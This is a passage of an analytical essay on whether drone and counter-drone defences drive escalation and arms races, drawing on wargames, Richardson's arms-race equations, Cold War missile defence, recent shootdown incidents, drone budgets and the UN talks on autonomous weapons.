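His shootdown scenario also involved an unarmed aircraft that was only taking pictures. Attack drones can kill people on the ground if they get past the defence. Shooting down attack drones could also keep the defender's own government from retaliating, because there would be fewer deaths to avenge. This benefit is plausible, but none of his games tested it.

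### RAND's game with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which both sides used autonomous systems widely. The game takes place in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate at that speed too.

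In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says that she and her colleagues had speculated about a world in which robots destroy only each other and nobody cares. Instead, the fighting escalated until people died, and she recalls that it was "a different game after that". This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that people react much more strongly to deaths than to lost machines, but it also suggests that a conflict between machines may not stay limited to machines.

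Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Giving a weapon more freedom to fire can make a threat credible because it leaves people less time to reconsider, but it can also backfire badly if the other side's machines misinterpret the signal. Wong and colleagues think machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. An article on the same game for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation expects that machines will sometimes have to deter each other. Automatic air defence batteries also raise the problem of interpretation, since a neighbour has to guess what will make them fire.

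RAND's game is much weaker evidence about cause and effect than Lin-Greenberg's, because it had no comparison group. Wong and colleagues did not run the same crisis with slower weapons or with a person approving every attack, so they can't tell whether the players would have escalated anyway. A tabletop game also contains no working autonomous weapons, so the rules or the players determine how fast the machines act and how much risk they take. The researchers call their report exploratory. It describes how machine speed could escalate a war, but a single game can't show how likely that is.

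### Experiments closer to autonomous weapons

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) comes closer to testing an autonomous weapon. It presented 107 national security experts with a fictional crisis between the United States and China involving the misfire of an AI weapon that could fire automatically. The experiment varied the weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and China's response. These comparisons can show whether people trust a more accurate weapon more, but not whether they would have behaved differently if a human had fired the weapon.

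Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, put remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles into a commercial board game to see how the vehicles would perform in battle. The game did not test whether a crisis would escalate. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used wargames as an experiment on AI and crisis decisions, with players who had at least ten years' experience.

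Blame is especially hard to assign with autonomous weapons, because a government can say that its drone malfunctioned, and this may be true. In RAND's exercise "Robot Insurgency", players had to respond to an attack of unclear origin. Measuring the effect of that uncertainty would require telling some teams who was responsible and withholding it from others. Another version could compare responses to an attack that a pilot ordered with responses to one that the owner blames on software. If victims accept that excuse, autonomy could make some incidents less dangerous, but it could also encourage governments to use the excuse for deliberate attacks.

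The Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used a tabletop game to look for ways to prevent accidents between uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refuses to, or agrees and then breaks them. The game gathered expert judgement and did not measure the rules' effect, but a government could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

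### A test of adaptive defences

None of these experiments compares a crisis in which the defence stays the same with one in which it keeps improving. Lin-Greenberg's games couldn't do so, because each team responded to a script rather than a live opponent. A team that lost a drone never found out whether its restraint had encouraged Katunia to shoot down another.

A direct test of how adaptation affects escalation would need players on both sides and several rounds. In one version, the defender would stop the same share of drones in every round. In another, the defence would improve after each round, and the attacker could respond by sending more drones, making them autonomous, attacking the defender's radars and crews, or giving up. The researcher would record how many drones each attacker launched, how many people died in the game, and whether either side hit new kinds of target. Repeating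 both versions with piloted and autonomous drones would show whether autonomy changes the result.

Such an experiment would need far more than seven games. Suppose that 20 per cent of teams escalate against a fixed defence and 50 per cent against an improving one. A researcher would need about 40 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With two teams of four in every game, that is about 640 people. This is a lot, but Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players in their wargame about cyber operations and nuclear weapons.

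Language models could play many more games than people, at much lower cost. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act as two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, and they argue for large-scale controlled games to find out what makes such players escalate. Those games would be valuable if governments let AI advise them in a crisis. *Human vs. Machine* reports that experts and language models behaved differently in the same game, so games between AI players are a less reliable way to predict what people would do. Researchers could use AI players to find the versions of a crisis in which an improving defence seems to matter most, then run those versions with people.

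## Arms buildups and real crises

No government has run that experiment, but an argument much older than drones implies what the result would be. When one state arms, its rival arms in reply, and the first state treats the reply as a new threat. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, expressed this argument as a pair of equations.

### Richardson's equations

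Let A and B stand for the value of two countries' arms. Each year they change as follows:

Change in A = k × B − a × A + g

Change in B = l × A − b × B + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Both arsenals settle at some level if k × l is smaller than a × b, and keep growing if it is larger.

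Richardson treated all arms alike, but A could be one country's attack drones and B the other's defences. Suppose both start at 50, a and b are 0.4, and g and h are 10. If k and l are 0.3, each country adds 15 in response to the other's arms (0.3 × 50), cuts 20 because of the burden of its own (0.4 × 50), and adds 10 because of its grievances, so it has 55 after a year. The table adds a second year and two other cases.

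| How each side reacts | Start (A, B) | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both moderately (0.3) | 50, 50 | 55, 55 | 59.5, 59.5 | 100, 100 |
| Both strongly (0.5) | 50, 50 | 65, 65 | 81.5, 81.5 | No limit |
| B moderately (0.3), while B's defences discourage A (−0.1) | 50, 50 | 35, 55 | 25.5, 53.5 | About 16, 37 |

In the last case the attacker buys fewer drones because the defence works, and the defender can eventually spend less too. Whether defences calm the competition therefore depends largely on k, the attacker's reaction to them.

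k is very hard to estimate. Richardson tested his equations on the spending of the two European alliances before 1914 and got a very good fit, but he had only four yearly increases to work with. Two arsenals can also grow together because g and h are large, in which case each country would have bought much the same weapons even if its rival's arsenal had not grown.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

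The best-known case is missile defence. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow, and American planners feared it would go on to defend the whole country. On the usual account, the United States responded by putting several warheads on each missile, each aimed at a separate target. This was a cheap way to overwhelm the defence, because the defender then needed several interceptors per missile. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, warned that an "action-reaction phenomenon" was driving the arms race. In the same speech he announced a small American missile defence against a Chinese attack.

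The first American missiles with multiple independently aimed warheads entered service in 1970. The United States kept its total at about 1,700 long-range missiles. But by the late 1970s, 550 of its land-based missiles carried three warheads each and nearly 500 of its submarine-based missiles carried about ten each, for a total of roughly 6,600 warheads on about 1,050 missiles.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The buildup continued despite these limits, which suggests that defences were not its main cause. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple warheads in the mid-1970s and continued after the United States shut down its only defended site in 1976. The Americans had about 66 warheads of this kind for each of the 100 interceptors Moscow was allowed, far more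 than they needed to get through.

Historians have found other reasons for the American decision. Ted Greenwood's 1975 study *Making the MIRV* describes a programme with several sponsors. The armed services wanted to hit more Soviet targets, engineers already had much of the technology, and McNamara could point to the extra warheads when he refused requests for more missiles. Many people would have wanted the weapon even without Soviet defences, though those defences were a good argument for it. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, objected to the action-reaction story. He showed that American forecasts in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, which counts against the idea that exaggerated fears drove American purchases.

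Britain is a clearer example of a country reacting to defence. It had too few missiles to overwhelm even the small missile defence system around Moscow, so it spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade with decoys and hardened warheads that entered service in 1982. Chevaline added no missiles, and each upgraded missile carried fewer warheads.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty may have prevented a larger buildup, since nobody knows how many warheads each side would have built against a nationwide defence. The United States withdrew from it in 2002. Russia has since developed Status-6 (also called Poseidon), a nuclear-armed torpedo that American missile defences can't stop. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) discuss reports that AI might help the torpedo evade anti-submarine forces, which would make it a partly autonomous response to missile defence.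 They think it would add only marginally to Russia's deterrent because it can't reach inland targets. It would also take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York, so it could still be travelling while the two governments were trying to end the war.

### Drone production and budgets

Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones and other uncrewed systems a year in 2022, and that more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. She calls this an increase of 900 per cent, but her figures give a 900-fold increase, or almost 90,000 per cent. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the second covers only FPV drones.

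The rise into the millions is real, though. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) gives a reported total of 4 million drones for 2025. Molloy's 4.5 million may be partly a target, because Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy that number of FPV drones during the year. The 2022 figure is a poor starting point because Ukrainian soldiers were then flying mainly Chinese commercial drones. The number of drones in use therefore grew much less than domestic production did.

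Russian President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024.

Both armies use up drones almost as fast as they can make them, so these totals alone don't show an arms race. Molloy puts Ukraine's consumption at more than 200,000 a month in 2025, or at least 2.4 million over the year. A country that made and used 2.4 million drones in a year would end it with no more than it had at the start, and would have had to replace them whatever its enemy was building. In Richardson's terms, war makes g and h very large, and both countries' output would rise steeply even if k and l were zero.

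Purchases by countries at peace are more informative. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and about $3.1 billion for defences against drones. In 2026 it also began a roughly $1 billion programme to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones. In June 2025, Britain promised to spend more than £4 billion on autonomous systems and nearly £1 billion on lasers and other directed-energy weapons over several years. Germany announced €10 billion for drones that October. The European Union's €150 billion defence loan scheme also covers drones and counter-drone systems, but governments can spend the money on many other things.

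China's published defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025, but the government does not publish how much of it goes on drones. At a parade in Beijing that September, it displayed large uncrewed aircraft and submarines, along with lasers and microwave weapons for shooting down drones. The parade shows what the government wants others to see, but it is little evidence of how many of these weapons China has.

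Even these purchases don't prove that rivals are reacting to each other. All these governments watched the same war in Ukraine and could have drawn the same lesson independently. Prices also fell, which would increase sales even without rivalry. Molloy says that three countries had armed drones in 2010, more than 40 by 2024, and 118 in 2026. The last jump is so large that the counts probably use different definitions. Still, many of the new owners have no obvious rival in a drone race.

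Showing that defences add to the competition would require evidence that a country bought more attack drones, or different ones, after a rival improved its defences, and that similar countries did not when their rivals' defences stayed the same. Russia's jet drones are the closest example, but their development began before Ukraine's interceptors had proved effective. The budgets are stronger evidence that drones lead governments to buy defences than that defences lead them to buy drones.

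### Two shootdowns by Turkey

After Syria shot down a Turkish jet in 2012, Turkey adopted stricter rules of engagement, under which it treated military aircraft approaching from Syria as a threat. Over the next three years it shot down a Syrian helicopter, a jet and a drone. On 16 October 2015 it shot down another drone, which had flown on into Turkish airspace after three warnings. American officials believed this drone was Russian, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish jets shot down drone near Syrian border*, but Russia did nothing.

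On 24 November a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. Turkey said the bomber had spent about 17 seconds in Turkish airspace and had ignored ten warnings. The crew may not have heard them, because the aircraft's standard radio couldn't receive the emergency channel that Turkey used. Syrian rebels killed the pilot as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt.

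Putin called the shootdown a "stab in the back" and promised retribution (Fortune, 2015). Russia moved long-range air defence missiles to its base in Syria and cut off contact with the Turkish military. It also imposed sanctions, which according to the American Society of International Law included bans on charter flights to Turkey, package holidays there and contract extensions for Turkish workers in Russia.

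The World, an American radio programme, treats the two incidents as a natural experiment, in which Russia ignored the loss of a drone but launched retaliatory airstrikes after losing a crewed jet. The comparison is imperfect because Russia insisted that all its drones were operating as planned, so officially it had not lost one. The airstrikes also hit rebels in northern Syria, whom Russia was already bombing, and Russia never attacked Turkey. An analysis from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy attributes this restraint mainly to Russia's interest in avoiding a confrontation with NATO.

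The deaths clearly made Russia's response harsher, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames would predict. But fear of a larger war seems to have limited what Russia did, even after it lost a pilot. One shootdown can also lead to others. Turkey's rules had made its defences quicker to fire because one of its own jets had been shot down in 2012.

### Iran and the American drone

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was over international waters, and Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

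The World argues that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a war. That was certainly one reason, since Trump gave it himself, but he had also campaigned against wars in the Middle East, and he might have gone ahead with a strike that was likely to kill nobody. The United States instead imposed new sanctions and reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers. The loss of a drone still brought the two countries close to an exchange of fire, which fits the survey in which about a fifth of officers chose an airstrike.

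An Iranian commander said that his forces could also have shot down a crewed American aircraft nearby but chose not to. If that is true, Iran made the same distinction as the officers in the surveys, who were much more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft. A month later the United States said that one of its warships had brought down an Iranian drone, and Iran denied losing any. A government can avoid a confrontation by denying that it lost a drone, as Russia may have done in 2015, but few could deny the loss of a pilot.

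### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India bombed targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan shot down an undisclosed number of Indian jets. Over the next three days both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border, the first time two nuclear-armed states had done so. India said Pakistan launched 300 to 400 in one night, and Pakistan said it had brought down 77 Indian drones by 9 May. Both governments claimed their defences had worked well.

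Neither government seemed especially angry about the drones it lost. Drones let both sides keep fighting without sending pilots across the border, which may have made the first exchanges less deadly. But the fighting continued to escalate. Indian officials thought Pakistan was using drones partly to test India's air defences, and India attacked Pakistani radars with loitering munitions. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one close to the army's headquarters, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases.

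The attacks on radars are the most worrying part, because a country that is losing its radars can't tell whether its enemy only wants to protect its own drones or is preparing a much larger attack. In this case, missiles followed within two days. The ceasefire later on 10 May probably owed more to American diplomacy and the fear of nuclear war than to air defences. Effective defences may still have helped by limiting civilian deaths, which let both governments claim success and stop.

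### Drones over NATO countries

About nineteen Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. Zagorodnyuk writes that they were intercepted, but Poland's government reported shooting down only three or four, and most of the others came down by themselves. He is right that the defence cost far more than the drones, several of which were unarmed decoys. Fighters had to fire air-to-air missiles, and one apparently went astray and damaged a house.

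Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members but did not attack the drones' launch sites. A few days later, Romanian fighter pilots followed another drone and decided not to shoot, partly because of the danger to people below. Unidentified drones also forced airports in Denmark to close that month, and authorities couldn't say who had sent them.

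No one died in Poland, and Russia denied targeting the country. Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course. Polish leaders rejected that explanation, partly because there were so many drones, but such accidents do happen. Ukraine's false satellite signals have sent drones into Belarus, so a successful defence in one country can create an incident in another. Doubt about Russia's intentions and the danger of a war between nuclear powers both made restraint easier to justify.

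The incursions led to more spending. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a network of drone defences that would be fully working by the end of 2027. The arms competition sped up while the crisis stayed limited. Zagorodnyuk asks what would happen if attacking drones outnumbered the fighters sent against them by ten to one. NATO's restraint after a night when nearly all the drones crashed harmlessly is weak evidence of how it would respond to an attack that killed people.

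### The pull towards launch sites and factories

Attacks on launch sites become more attractive when a defence is failing. If a defender stops 95 per cent of incoming drones, destroying 100 drones in a depot prevents only about five from getting through. If it stops 55 per cent, as Ukraine did with jet drones in September 2026, the same raid prevents 45 from getting through. In late November, Ukraine could have halved the number of jet drones getting through either by raising its interception rate from 77 to about 89 per cent or by destroying half of the drones before launch.

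This reasoning explains why Britain bombed V-1 sites, why Israel hunted Iranian launchers, and why Ukraine has repeatedly attacked drone depots and the factory at Alabuga. Such raids may still fail because launchers can move and factories can disperse, and the drones used in a raid might have been more useful elsewhere.

Escalation from Ukraine's raids is hard to find, because Russia was already attacking Ukrainian factories and cities with most of the conventional weapons it had. The risk is greater when outside powers are involved. The United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia until November 2024, largely because it feared Russia's reaction. Within a week of the change, Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at a Ukrainian city, but it didn't attack any of Ukraine's allies.

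For two countries still at peace, a failing defence could be much more dangerous. Leaders who think they can stop most of a first salvo can wait to see whether it comes. If they expect half of it to get through, they have a reason to bomb the launch sites first, and the other country has a reason to launch before those sites are hit. An improving defence can reduce the pressure to strike first, provided that leaders believe in it.

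### Nuclear forces

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries smuggled close to Russian air bases, and destroyed perhaps ten or more aircraft. Its security service said that some drones that lost their signal completed the mission using AI. The main targets were heavy bombers that had been firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so the raid was a strike on launchers in the sense just described. But the bombers are also part of Russia's nuclear forces. The previous November, Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine to list a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. Russia responded to the raid with conventional attacks on Ukraine.

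Bombers parked in the open are the easiest nuclear weapons to find. Countries rely much more on submarines and mobile missiles for retaliation. In principle, autonomous systems could threaten those too, with software searching satellite images for missile launchers and uncrewed vessels following submarines. Horowitz and colleagues think people overstate this danger. An attacker has to keep track of every launcher at the same time, despite decoys and damaged sensors, and strike each one before it moves or fires. Finding, identifying and attacking a single submarine can take hours or days.

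The arithmetic supports Horowitz and colleagues (2019) on large arsenals. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each mobile launcher, independently of the others, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers of a large nuclear power, and on average five survive. Against a country with 20 launchers, the chance of destroying them all rises to 36 per cent, so small nuclear powers have much more reason to worry. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, although this helps more with finding launchers than with hitting them all in time.

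Missile defences make the problem worse. If the five surviving launchers each fire one missile and the attacker's defences stop 80 per cent, the attacker should expect one hit. He might still find that unacceptable, but the other country can't be sure. A defence that would be useless against the full arsenal could become valuable after a first strike, which was one of the concerns behind the 1972 treaty.

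Beliefs about military capabilities can matter as much as the capabilities themselves. Horowitz and colleagues argue that countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate are the most likely to accept risky automation, for example in early warning or launch procedures. If autonomous weapons gave one side a large conventional advantage, the weaker side might also rely more on nuclear weapons.

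### The UN talks

International talks on autonomous weapons have so far produced no binding limits. The 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and their review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that they gave an expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

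*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations, whereas *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from both Russia and the United States. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward.

None of the main proposals has separate rules for defensive systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, regardless of whether it is used to attack or defend. A speaker at a later session explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose the class of target in advance and the machine picks the individual objects. An air defence gun or interceptor drone that selects its own targets would therefore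 fall under the definition. But the draft leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which governments could use to exempt air defences.

The draft mentions countermeasures once, where it would let states keep a minimum number of otherwise forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. This would help defenders prepare, but other countries would find it hard to check that a stockpile was really for that purpose.

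The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules that would still allow most air defences. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Under these rules, an automatic gun could fire at incoming missiles but not at approaching people. The December draft contained a similar restriction, but the ICRC says that a later version dropped it.

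An exemption for defences would be hard to write. The Pentagon's directive exempts some systems from senior review if an operator supervises them and they protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. That rule works for a gun on a ship, but much less well for interceptor drones, because they resemble attack drones.

The UN drafts also deal with how armies may use autonomous weapons. They would not limit the number of attack drones or interceptors, so governments could keep buying both even under a binding agreement along these lines. The 1972 treaty, by contrast, limited the number of interceptors and launchers at known sites, which satellites could watch.
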